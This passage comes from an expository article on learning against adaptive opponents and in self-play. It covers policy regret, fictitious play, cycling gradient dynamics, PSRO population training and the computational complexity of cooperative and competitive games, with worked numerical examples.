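The method makes only T/τ choices, but each one lasts τ rounds, which gives the first term. The second term covers the m misleading rounds in each block, and the third covers any leftover rounds. Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. For EXP3, the best block length is proportional to the cube root of T, and the policy regret then grows as T^(2/3).

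In a 10,000-round game with two arms and an opponent with memory 1, blocks of 10 make the three terms 985, 1,000 and 10, so the policy regret is at most 1,995, or 0.20 a round. EXP3's external regret over the same game is at most 312. Over a million rounds, with blocks of 47, the bound on policy regret is about 42,700, or 0.04 a round. The learner doesn't need to know m, but the bound grows with it. With m = 9 and blocks of 10, the bound for 10,000 rounds is 9,995, nearly the most that any learner could lose.

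In 2012, Arora and colleagues didn't know whether any method could beat this rate. According to Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, Dekel and others settled the question for bandits in 2014 by proving that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate. The hard case in that proof is a bandit problem with a penalty for switching arms.

"Memory" here means memory of the learner's actions only. An opponent who can also see its own last move may need just one round of memory to punish a single defection forever. Suppose it defects whenever either player defected in the previous round. After the learner defects once, the opponent defects, sees its own defection in the next round, and keeps defecting for the rest of the game. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that passing information forward in this way can make low regret impossible even with one round of memory. They therefore require memory to fade. If two histories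 end with the same n rounds, the opponent must respond to them almost identically, and the permitted difference shrinks exponentially as n grows.

### Combination locks in Markov games

In a Markov game, an opponent with memory can hurt the learner within a single episode, meaning one play of the game from start to finish. Liu, Wang and Jin study zero-sum Markov games with K episodes of H steps each, in which the learner sees the state and the opponent's actions. They measure the learner's external regret against the best fixed Markov policy, where a Markov policy depends only on the current state and the number of steps taken.

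If the opponent plays a fixed Markov policy, the learner faces an ordinary MDP. But if the opponent's fixed policy depends on the episode's history, the regret can be at least proportional to the smaller of 2^H and K, where H is the episode length and K is the number of episodes. As in poker, the fixed opponent is still part of an MDP if the state includes everything that has happened in the episode. However, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with H, and the learner may have to try a large share of them.

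The hard case works like a combination lock. At every step but the last, one of four actions is correct, but the learner sees the same thing whether it chooses right or wrong. At the last step, it earns 1 if the whole sequence was correct and 0 otherwise. Liu, Wang and Jin turn this into a game by letting the opponent remember the learner's actions and decide what the learner sees and earns.

With H = 11 there are 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million, and each failure rules out only one. If the learner could see immediately that an action was wrong, it would make at most three wrong guesses at each step and could open the lock after at most 30 failed episodes.

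An opponent without memory can be just as hard to learn against. In a second result, the opponent draws one of H Markov policies at random before each episode and doesn't reveal which. The regret can then be at least proportional to min(2^H, K)/H, because the learner never knows which policy it is facing.

The picture changes if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, including what it would have done in situations that never arose. The regret against Markov policies then grows only as the square root of K, even if the opponent's own policies depend on the history. The learner can now estimate what every Markov policy would have earned in that episode, so it can treat each policy as a single action and use a method like Hedge. With two actions, ten states and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic Markov policies, but the natural logarithm of that number, which is what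 counts in Hedge's bound, is only 69. (Liu, Wang and Jin also show that the computation is probably intractable in general.)

The baseline can also include policies that use the history. If the opponent draws on a small set of policies and reveals them, the regret still grows only as the square root of K. If the set is very large, revealing them may not help. Suppose the opponent tosses a coin at each of 21 steps, which amounts to drawing one of about two million policies, and the learner earns 1 if it guesses the last toss. Over 1,000 episodes, any learner earns 500 on average. But the first 20 tosses have about a million possible results, so the same sequence rarely appears in two episodes. In hindsight, a policy that looked up the first 20 tosses in the right table would have guessed the last one correctly nearly every time, so the regret is almost 500. This is a weak reason to call the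 problem hard, since nobody could have known which table to use.

### Guaranteeing the value is easier

A learner can aim lower, for an average payoff close to the game's minimax value. According to Liu, Wang and Jin, the R-max algorithm (2002) achieves this against any opponent. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) cites a later algorithm by Tian and others whose total shortfall below the minimax value grows only as the square root of the number of episodes, whatever the opponent does.

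An agent can learn to stay safe in games where it can't learn to exploit its opponent fully. One reason is that the game's value doesn't depend on the opponent, so the agent doesn't have to work out which opponent it is facing.

Another reason is that safety may require very little of the learner. In the lock game, the opponent controls the payment, and the worst opponent never pays, so the minimax value is 0. A learner that never opens the lock earns 0 in every episode and meets the guarantee exactly, while the policy that knows the code would have earned K. The guarantee is more useful in a game like poker, where an agent that plays badly can earn far less than the minimax value.

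### Which responses a learner can predict

Liu, Wang and Jin measured external regret, so their positive results don't account for how the opponent would have responded if the learner had played differently. Nguyen-Tang and Arora instead study policy regret in Markov games. Their opponent can see the learner's policies for the current and earlier episodes, and responds with its own policy. They ask which restrictions on these responses make learning possible.

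Here, an opponent has memory m if its response depends only on the learner's last m policies, including the current one. It is stationary if the rule it uses to respond to those policies never changes. It is consistent if its behavior in a given state at a given step depends only on what the learner's policies do in that state at that step.

| Opponent | Policy regret over T episodes |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | Can be proportional to T |
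| Bounded memory | Can be √T times a factor exponential in H |
| Bounded memory, stationary | Can be proportional to T or to the number of learner policies, whichever is smaller |
| Bounded memory, stationary, consistent | At most about √T, times factors that depend on the game |

The first row follows from the first-move argument, with policies in place of actions. The second uses an opponent who ignores the learner but keeps changing policy in secret. In the third, the opponent lets the learner earn something only by playing one particular policy. The other policies give no clue to which one it is, so the learner has to try them one at a time.

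Consistency removes this problem. Suppose a game has two actions, three states and five steps. The learner has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, deterministic policies. If the opponent is stationary, consistent and has memory 1, the learner only needs to find out how the opponent responds to each of the 30 combinations of action, state and step. For longer memories, the bound also gets worse if some states are reachable but rarely visited. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that this is unavoidable but haven't proved it.

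They also show that revealing the opponent's policy after each episode doesn't help with policy regret in general. The learner finds out how the opponent responded to the learner's policy, but policy regret depends on how the opponent would have responded to other policies.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for self-interested opponents, who gain nothing by responding arbitrarily. This seems too generous, because an opponent who plans ahead will often break the condition. Suppose the opponent first sends the learner into one of two rooms, and the learner plays well in one and badly in the other. The opponent's best response is to choose the room where the learner plays badly. Two learner policies that agree at the entrance but play badly in different rooms will therefore get different responses at the entrance.

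*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) later replaces consistency with smoothness, the assumption that a small change in the learner's policy, as it appears to the opponent, changes the response only slightly. The state can be partly hidden, but a short run of observations must reveal enough about how the game works, which rules out combination locks. Under these and some technical assumptions, policy regret against an opponent with bounded memory grows roughly as √T.

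Arora's algorithm changes policy rarely, because after each change it has to wait until the opponent's memory reflects the new policy. It chooses the policy that looks best under the most favorable model that still fits the data, and drops it as soon as new data contradict that model. Without this test, a single bad choice could last for a large share of the game.

Smoothness also excludes some sensible opponents, such as one who always plays a best response to the learner's current policy. In matching pennies, this opponent switches from always heads to always tails as the learner's probability of heads rises past one half. The opponent is still learnable, because the best fixed policy against it earns exactly the minimax value. As Nguyen-Tang and Arora point out, an algorithm that guarantees this value therefore has low policy regret.

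### Is hostility what makes learning hard?

An opponent who plays a best response in every episode does as much damage as possible to the learner's current policy, yet it is still learnable. These results therefore do not show that hostility alone makes learning hard.

The opponent in the first-move proof isn't trying to minimize the learner's payoff. If it were, it would impose a loss of 1 every round, whatever the first move was. Every fixed action would then lose as much as the learner did, and the policy regret would be zero. The regret exists only because the opponent would have imposed smaller losses on a learner who started differently. Similarly, the regret in the lock example comes from the reward that someone who knew the code would get.

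The proofs depend on memory, hidden information and mistakes that the learner can't undo, and an indifferent environment can have all three. Suppose a walker must choose one of 100 unmarked paths, one of which ends in a pit with no way out. A walker who falls in loses 1 in each of the next 10,000 rounds. If the pit's position is random, any walker's expected loss is 100. The other 99 paths lead to no loss, so the policy regret is also 100, and it grows in proportion to the length of the game, as in the first-move proof.

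Liu, Wang and Jin also took both of their hard Markov games from single-agent problems, one with a hidden state and the other with a hidden choice among several MDPs. The opponent only imitates that environment. Arora's proof that no algorithm can beat the square-root rate uses an opponent who plays the same action in every episode. The learner faces an ordinary bandit problem, in which it has to find which of several routes gives a reward slightly more often than the rest.

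Ryabko and Hutter studied environments in general and proved in 2008 that an agent can eventually learn to do well in those that let it recover quickly from mistakes. Arora and colleagues observe that bounded memory serves the same purpose in their own theorem, because the learner's past mistakes stop affecting an opponent that forgets them.

A hostile opponent also looks for the learner's weak points. An enemy who knows the walker's habits will dig the pit on the path the walker is most likely to take. A walker who always takes the first path then loses 10,000 instead of an expected 100, while one who picks a path at random still loses 100 on average. The opponent who copies EXP3 also depends on this kind of targeting, because it has to know which method the learner uses.

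There is still some reason to think hostile environments are harder in practice. A lock that gives no feedback until the last digit is unlikely to arise in nature, but people build such locks to keep others out. An opponent with something to protect often has good reason to hide information and punish mistakes. How often indifferent environments have the same effects is an empirical question that can't be settled by worst-case theorems.

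## What happens when both sides keep learning

An agent's opponent may also be learning, as it always is in self-play, where a policy trains against copies of itself. Each side's progress then changes the problem the other is trying to solve, and both policies may keep changing without either becoming harder to beat. Whether this happens depends on the game and on how the players update their policies.

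### Taking turns to improve

In best-response dynamics, the players take turns. On its turn, each player switches to a best response to the others' current strategies, unless it is already playing one. The process stops when no player can gain by switching alone, which means the players have reached a Nash equilibrium.

If the players all receive the same payoff and have finitely many actions, the process has to stop, because every switch raises the shared payoff and so no combination of actions can occur twice. But it may stop at a poor equilibrium. Suppose two colleagues earn 10 each if they both use a new filing system, 1 each if they both use the old one, and nothing if they use different ones. If both use the old system, neither will switch, because switching alone would lower the payoff from 1 to 0.

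In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley extended this argument to potential games, in which the players' payoffs may differ. *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2007) uses a broad version of their definition. A game has an ordinal potential if we can assign a number to each combination of actions so that, when only one player switches actions, the number rises if and only if that player's payoff rises.

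Traffic is a standard example. Ten commuters choose between two roads. A journey takes two minutes per car on road A and three minutes per car on road B. The potential is the negative of a sum with one term per car, which is 2 + 4 + 6 and so on for road A plus 3 + 6 + 9 and so on for road B. When a commuter changes roads, this sum changes by exactly as much as that commuter's journey time. Every switch that saves the commuter time therefore lowers the sum, so the switching must stop. It stops with six cars on road A and four on road B, when everyone's journey takes 12 minutes.

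The commuters must take turns for this to work. If all ten start on road A and respond to yesterday's traffic at the same time, they all move to road B, expecting a three-minute journey. It takes 30 minutes, so they all move back the next day. Berger makes the same point about two players who fail to coordinate, both switch, and fail again. Gentler learning rules can overshoot too. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017) describes cycles and even chaos when players in traffic games like this one use Hedge with a fixed learning rate.

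In rock-paper-scissors, players who keep switching to their best response never settle, even when they take turns. Suppose Ann starts with Rock and Bob with Scissors. Bob switches to Paper, Ann to Scissors, Bob to Rock, Ann to Paper, Bob to Scissors, and Ann to Rock. Each switch turns a loss into a win, but after six switches they are back where they started. The process can stop only at an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, and this game has none.

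### Fictitious play

In 1949, George Brown of the RAND Corporation suggested responding to the opponent's whole history instead of its latest move. In his method, called fictitious play, each player counts how often the opponent has made each move and plays a best response to those frequencies. This would make sense if the opponent drew its moves from a fixed policy, but the opponent is adapting in the same way.

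Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that, in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of both players' average policies approaches zero under fictitious play. A player's average policy chooses each move with a probability equal to how often the player has chosen it so far.

Her proof tracks a gap, defined as the sum of the two exploitabilities multiplied by the number of rounds played. It divides the game into long stretches of equal length. If some move is never a best response during a stretch, the players are effectively playing a smaller game without it. The proof assumes the theorem holds for smaller games, so the gap grows very little. If every move is a best response at some point in the stretch, no move can be far behind the others by the end. The gap is then at most four times the largest payoff times the length of the stretch, however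 many rounds came before. In both cases, the gap divided by the number of rounds approaches zero.

We can follow this in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose both players start with Rock and, if two moves look equally good, stay with the one they played last. They then make the same moves throughout:

| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Next move | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
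| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Scissors | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Rock | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | Paper | 0.21 |
| 31 | 10 | 15 | 6 | Scissors | 0.16 |
| 9,964 | 3,403 | 3,240 | 3,321 | Paper | 0.008 |

After the first round, the players repeat Paper 3 times, Scissors 6 times, Rock 9 times, Paper 12 times, and so on. Each run is longer than the last but makes up a smaller share of all the rounds played, so the average frequency of each move converges.

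In this example, halving the exploitability takes about four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always converges at this rate. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, using a game in which each player picks one of n moves and one player wins 1 if the moves match and nothing otherwise. If the players break ties in an unlucky way, the exploitability can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n), where t is the number of rounds. With ten moves, halving it would take about 1,000 times as many rounds.

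Shapley showed in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) that even the average may never settle if the game is not zero-sum. One version of his example is rock-paper-scissors with 2 for a win, 1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so both players want to avoid draws. If they start with Rock against Scissors, fictitious play takes them repeatedly through the six combinations that aren't draws. After the first round, they stay at successive combinations for 3, 9, 24 and 63 rounds, with each stay eventually about two and a half times as long as the one before. The latest stay always makes up a large part of the history, so the average keeps swinging. The players earn 3 between them in every round, more than the average of 2 they would earn at the equilibrium, where both play each move a third of the time.

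Cooperative aims don't guarantee convergence either. In *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Foster and Young found coordination games in which fictitious play never converges. Players who eventually forget old moves and occasionally act at random do coordinate in the long run, with probability one. Berger notes that Foster and Young's game has no ordinal potential. For games that do have one, he proved that fictitious play converges to an equilibrium if the players update in turn, as Brown originally proposed, and no two of a player's actions earn the same payoff against the same opposing move.

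### An average can hide an exploitable policy

In the rock-paper-scissors table, the average policy after 9,964 rounds has an exploitability of only 0.008. But in every round, each player makes one move with certainty, and an opponent who knew that move would win, so the current policy always has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. This would be true even if a player spent exactly equal time on the three moves, which would make the average policy unexploitable.

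Developers usually stop training and deploy the latest network, but Robinson's theorem is about the average of everything the learner has played. To get the average's protection, they would have to keep the old policies and draw one at random before each game, much as the Nash-portfolio drew a seed for GnuGo. Averaging the networks' weights isn't a substitute, because the resulting network doesn't generally behave like a random choice among the originals.

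The same thing can happen when people play. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports experiments in which fixed pairs of people repeatedly played one of two games with three moves each. Theory predicted that learning would be stable in one game and unstable in the other. In both, average play came close to equilibrium, although people's actual play cycled strongly.

Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case because every deterministic policy in it is completely exploitable. In other games, snapshots from self-play can become much harder to exploit, as Solly's did in Liar's Poker. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) gives a modified version of fictitious play in which the policies used in each round converge, as well as their average.

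### Small steps that spiral outwards

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which makes small changes in whatever direction improves the score fastest instead of jumping to a best response. In zero-sum games, these small steps often don't prevent cycling.

Take a game in which one player picks a number x, the other picks a number y, and the score is u = xy. The first player wants a low score and the second wants a high one. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, since neither can change the score while the other stays at zero. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, their new numbers are

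new x = x − ηy and new y = y + ηx

To find the new distance from the equilibrium, square these and add them:

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1 the factor is about 1.005, so after 100 steps the players are 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium as when they started, and after 1,000 steps, 145 times as far.

Each player's best direction depends on the other's position, and their combined step is at right angles to the line that leads to the equilibrium. A straight step in that direction, from a point on a circle centered on the equilibrium, always ends slightly outside the circle. With infinitely small steps, the players would go around the same circle forever. If they take turns, so that the second player responds to the first player's new x, they stay within fixed bounds but still don't approach the equilibrium.

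*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of learning rules, including Hedge and a form of gradient learning, in the limit of infinitely small steps. It proves that if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, then from almost any starting point the players return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. In games without such an equilibrium, the players gradually drop the actions that no equilibrium uses and then cycle among the rest. They settle down only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomizes in it.

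The proof has two parts. The first shows that a quantity that acts as a measure of distance from the equilibrium never changes, just as x² + y² stays constant on a circle, so the players can't wander off indefinitely. The second shows that, in suitable coordinates, a cloud of starting points keeps its volume as it moves, so it can't shrink to a single point. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that any motion with both properties keeps returning to where it has been. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) compares the constant quantity to the energy of a frictionless physical system.

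Low regret isn't evidence that the policies have settled. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the players' average regret falls in proportion to 1/t even while their policies cycle.

Real algorithms take steps of finite size, which makes matters worse. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that when both players use Hedge in a game whose equilibrium uses every action, they move away from that equilibrium and towards policies that give some actions almost no probability. This can happen even if the step size shrinks over time.

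In a second paper, *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) studied gradient learning with a fixed step in games like matching pennies. Unless the players start at the equilibrium, eventually at least one of them is always playing deterministically. In matching pennies, an opponent who knew that player's policy would win every round. Yet the players' average policies converge to the exact equilibrium, and their regret grows only as √T. The scores that determine the policies circle the equilibrium. Each turn adds a constant amount to their distance from it and takes time proportional to that distance, so the turns lengthen, rather like the runs in fictitious play.

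### Updates that do settle

These results are about particular learning rules, and fairly small changes to the rules can make play converge. In one such change, called optimism, each player replaces the current gradient in its update with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This is the value the next gradient would have if it changed again by as much as it just did, so each player is in effect stepping along a predicted gradient.

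In the game u = xy, optimism makes the players spiral inward instead of outward. With η = 0.1 and an ordinary first step, their distance from the equilibrium falls to about 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps and to less than 0.01 in 1,000. Earlier results covered games like this one, where players can choose any number. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) extended them to an optimistic version of Hedge, for players who choose probabilities. Much of the interest in these results came from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

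Another remedy is regularization, a penalty that pulls each player towards a chosen default. If each player in u = xy has a small penalty for moving away from zero, their steps point slightly inwards as well as sideways. A penalty of 0.05x² for one player and 0.05y² for the other also brings the distance down to about 0.61 in 100 steps. This example makes the method look better than it usually is, because the default happens to be the equilibrium. Normally, the penalty moves the point where the players settle, so it has to be weak or fade over time.

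The last iterate is the policy after the latest update, and a guarantee of last-iterate convergence covers the snapshot that a developer would release. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) reports that the field has gradually shifted its attention from averages to last iterates. The best possible convergence speed is not fully understood, even for simple zero-sum games.

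How quickly players converge depends heavily on what they can see. *The Harder Path* (2026) considers players who learn separately and observe only their own payoffs. The error in their average policies can shrink as T^(−1/2), but the error in their last iterates can't, in general, shrink faster than T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, reducing the error to 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the average and at least 100 million for the last iterate.

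The difficulty arises because an opponent near its equilibrium policy gives the agent very little information about how to find its own. In matching pennies, if the opponent shows heads 51 per cent of the time, the agent gains 0.02 a round on average by playing heads and loses 0.02 by playing tails. The agent needs thousands of rounds to detect this difference reliably, and a hundred times as many if the opponent gets ten times closer to an even mix.

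Seeing the opponent's actions removes most of this disadvantage. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives a method whose last iterate converges at the faster T^(−1/2) rate. It describes a 2025 result that reaches this rate without seeing the opponent's actions, but only in games whose only equilibrium involves no randomizing, and with constants that can be arbitrarily large.

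Other recent work concerns methods closer to those used in practice. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) addresses regret matching, a family of methods that poker researchers use to compute equilibria. "Linearly" here means the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step, which is much faster than T^(−1/2). *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies last-iterate convergence in games with several states. So zero-sum games don't by themselves make training unstable, although the most familiar learning rules are unstable in many of them. The theorems assume exact or well-behaved calculations, an assumption that large neural networks may not satisfy.

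### Games without a best player

Self-play works well if beating your present self means you have improved overall. This is true in a transitive game, which *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) defines as one where every policy has a rating and the result between two policies is the difference between their ratings. In a purely cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors, no policy is better overall, because each policy's wins and losses across all opponents cancel out.

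*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) proves that any two-player zero-sum game in which both sides have the same options is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. For example, suppose program A beats B by an average of 0.7, B beats C by 0.7, and C beats A by 0.1. Averaging each program's results, including a draw against itself, gives these ratings:

| Program | Rating | Share in the equilibrium mix |
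|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | 7/15 |
| B | 0 | 1/15 |
| C | −0.2 | 7/15 |

The ratings predict that A will beat C by 0.4, but A loses by 0.1. Subtracting the ratings' predictions from the actual results leaves a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.5. C has the lowest rating, but it appears in the equilibrium mix as often as A does because it is the only program that beats A. A developer who kept only the highest-rated program would have an exploitable policy.

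Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, suggest that the games people actually play are shaped like a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the number of cycles among policies of about the same strength. There are many cycles at middling strength and few near the top or the bottom. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a wide class of games has this shape and find it in nine real games.

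Nash clustering measures the width. It starts with a table of results between policies, finds the table's equilibrium, groups the policies that the equilibrium uses, removes them, and repeats with the rest. In a transitive game, each group would contain only one policy, apart from ties. A large group indicates many cycles.

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same spinning top in human games from two chess websites. The groups were never much larger than 50, so a training pool of about 50 policies could cover the cycles at any given level. *JiangJun* (2023) analyzed more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found that cycles became less common towards both ends of the rating scale.

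Even very strong programs could still be vulnerable to cycles. The human records don't rule this out, because they describe ordinary opponents, none of them trained solely to beat one particular program. The top of the spinning top also represents nearly perfect play, and a program can be far better than any human without being close to perfect.

### Training against a growing pool

A learner that trains only against its latest self can forget how to beat older policies. Population methods keep those policies as opponents. The best-known framework is policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced. It starts with a small pool of policies for each player and repeats three steps:

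1. Play the policies in the pool against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game and choose a mix of policies for each player, usually the equilibrium.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a best response to the other player's mix, and add it to the pool.

PSRO freezes the opponents in step 3, so the learner faces a fixed environment, as an exploiter does. This turns a problem with a changing opponent into a series of problems with fixed ones.

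Suppose both players start with only Rock. The best response is Paper, which joins the pool. Paper is then the equilibrium of the small game, so the next best response is Scissors, which also joins. The pool now contains all three moves, and its equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can do better than break even against that mix, so the process stops. Best-response dynamics would also go from Rock to Paper to Scissors, but would then return to Rock.

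In two-player zero-sum games, the pool's equilibrium approaches the equilibrium of the full game as the pool grows, according to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022). In the worst case, reaching it may require almost every policy in the game. For example, the owner of a three-digit bicycle lock has zero exploitability only when drawing from all 1,000 codes. But a much smaller pool can still help a lot. With 50 codes, a thief who knows the pool opens the lock one time in 50, and the owner's exploitability is 0.038, down from 1.998 with a single code.

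*Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data to find each new policy and doesn't guarantee a good one. If it misses a best response, the pool may look safe when it isn't. Filling in the table also takes a lot of computation. With 50 policies on each side there are 2,500 pairings, and adding one policy to each side means testing another 101. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) says these test games use the most computation and proposes a way to do without them. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that the usual guarantees don't hold outside two-player zero-sum games.

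DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy video game StarCraft II, used a related approach on a very large scale. Its main agents trained against themselves and against saved policies from a league of past and present agents. The league also contained exploiters, some of which trained only to beat the current main agents, while others looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. An exploiter could be useful without being a good all-round player, because it only had to find a weakness that the main agents then had to learn to defend against.

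In 2019, AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. It played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents had little chance to study it or prepare for a rematch. The rating is therefore strong evidence of how well it did against good players who hadn't prepared for it, but it doesn't measure how exploitable the program was.

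## Whether hostile environments are harder than cooperative ones

If hostile environments were harder in general, finding a good policy should take more computation against an opponent than with a partner. We can test this with complexity theory, which sorts problems by how quickly the worst-case time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of their description. This assumes that the planner already knows all the rules.

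P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that doubling the length of the problem's description multiplies the running time by at most a fixed factor. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those for which every "no" has one. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, and EXP contains those that can be solved in exponential time. NEXP is like NP, but the proofs can be exponentially long.

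PPAD contains problems that always have a solution, although finding it may mean following a very long chain of steps. NEXP^NP is NEXP with the added ability to get the answer to any NP question in one step. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

| Setting | Goals | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One move each, payoffs listed in a table | Shared | Polynomial time |
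| | Opposed | Polynomial time (linear programming) |
| | Partly opposed | PPAD-complete |
| Many moves, everyone sees the state | One agent, or shared (MDP) | Polynomial time |
| | Opposed, taking turns (simple stochastic game) | In NP and coNP, no polynomial algorithm known |
| Many moves, separate observations | One agent (POMDP) | PSPACE-complete |
| | Shared, two or more agents (Dec-POMDP) | NEXP-complete |
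| | Opposed, one against one | EXP |
| | Opposed, teams of two or more | NEXP^NP-complete |

In a one-move game with a shared goal, the planner only has to find the largest number in the table. A zero-sum game takes more work because the planner has to find the highest payoff w that the agent can guarantee against every opposing move. In the lopsided game with a value of −1/3, the conditions were 4p − 1 ≥ w and −2p ≥ w. These conditions never multiply one unknown by another, so finding the highest w is a linear program. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time.

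One-move games are hardest when the players' interests are only partly opposed. The other player no longer does whatever is worst for the agent, so the planner has to work out both policies together. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete even with two players.

Opposition seems to make planning harder when there are many moves and everyone can see the state. Partners can plan as if they were one agent choosing a joint action, so they face an MDP. In a simple stochastic game, two opponents and chance move a token around a network, and one player wants it to reach a target. *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Allen, 2015) recounts Anne Condon's 1992 proof that these games are in both NP and coNP. A policy for one of the players serves as the proof of a "yes" or a "no".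 Once we fix that policy, the other player faces an MDP, so we can check in polynomial time how much the policy guarantees.

### Partners who see different things

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, study teams whose members each get their own observations, such as robots playing soccer with little chance to communicate. Their model, the Dec-POMDP, extends the POMDP, in which a single agent can't see the whole state. They prove that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete for two or more agents, even when the game has fewer steps than states. Because P and NEXP are provably different, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem. Nobody has proved the same for simple stochastic games or PSPACE-complete problems.

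The difficulty comes from planning for both agents at once. With two actions and two possible observations per step, an agent that makes ten decisions can have 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 different histories. A lone agent can work backwards and choose the best action after each history. With a partner, the value of an action depends on what the partner is doing, which depends on observations the agent hasn't seen. The planner therefore has to choose both agents' whole policies together, and each agent has about 10³⁰⁸ deterministic policies.

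*Competition adds complexity* (Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2007) simplifies the proof that this is as hard as anything in NEXP. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether patterned tiles can cover a huge square board so that all neighboring tiles match. It turns this problem into a game that resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms. Each agent hears one position on the board and names a tile for it. The agents must name the same tile if their positions are the same, and matching tiles if their positions are next to each other. Neither agent knows the other's position, so they can be sure of passing only if they have agreed on a complete, correct tiling in advance.

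No player in this game wants the team to fail. On a board of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, there are 3,143,680 equally likely pairs of positions. The team receives a reward of 1 for passing and −4,194,304 for failing, so a plan that fails for even one pair has a negative expected reward. The rules are short because 20 bits can specify a position, but the plan has to cover about a million squares.

Two opponents with separate observations seem easier to plan for than two partners. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, reports that two-player zero-sum games with private information, such as two-player poker, correspond exactly to EXP, provided both players can randomize and remember everything they have seen and done. EXP is contained in NEXP, and most theorists believe it is smaller.

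Feigenbaum also reports that the complexity class rises from EXP to NEXP if the agent forgets some of what it has seen and its opponent doesn't. A team that agrees on a plan in advance is much like a forgetful player, because the member who acts next doesn't know what the others saw. This suggests that the extra difficulty comes from dividing knowledge among the team, and that a single opponent doesn't raise the class any further.

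Adding an opposing team seems to make planning harder. Goldsmith and Mundhenk ask whether one team can guarantee a positive reward whatever the other team does. In their construction, the second team tries to produce a tiling that starts with the last row of the first team's tiling. If it succeeds, the first team's total reward falls to zero. The first team therefore needs a tiling that the second team cannot continue, and the planner has to check each candidate against every possible reply. With at least two agents on each team, the problem is NEXP^NP-complete. That makes it at least as hard as any problem in NEXP and probably harder, though nobody has proved that the two classes differ.

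Goldsmith and Mundhenk conclude that competition makes computation more complex, but add that to show this "we needed teamwork". They left the one-against-one case open. Their definition also allows only deterministic policies, which seems unfair to the defending team. Under that restriction, a player of matching pennies can guarantee nothing better than a loss, whereas tossing a coin would guarantee breaking even on average.

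Allen objects that an opposing team in this problem may ruin itself just to hurt the first team. In Allen's version, the first team only has to do well when the second team does well too. This version is still NEXP^NP-complete for teams of any size, so making the opponent less hostile doesn't necessarily make the problem easier.

A single agent can face a harder problem than any in the table. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 2003 that POMDPs with no time limit are undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve all of them.

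### Games against nature

In *Games against nature* (1985), Christos Papadimitriou replaced a malicious opponent with a random one. In the original game, two players take turns setting the variables in a logical formula to true or false, and the first player wins if the formula comes out true. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete. In Papadimitriou's version, coin tosses replace the second player, and the question is whether the first player can win at least half the time. Feigenbaum explains that this problem is also PSPACE-complete.

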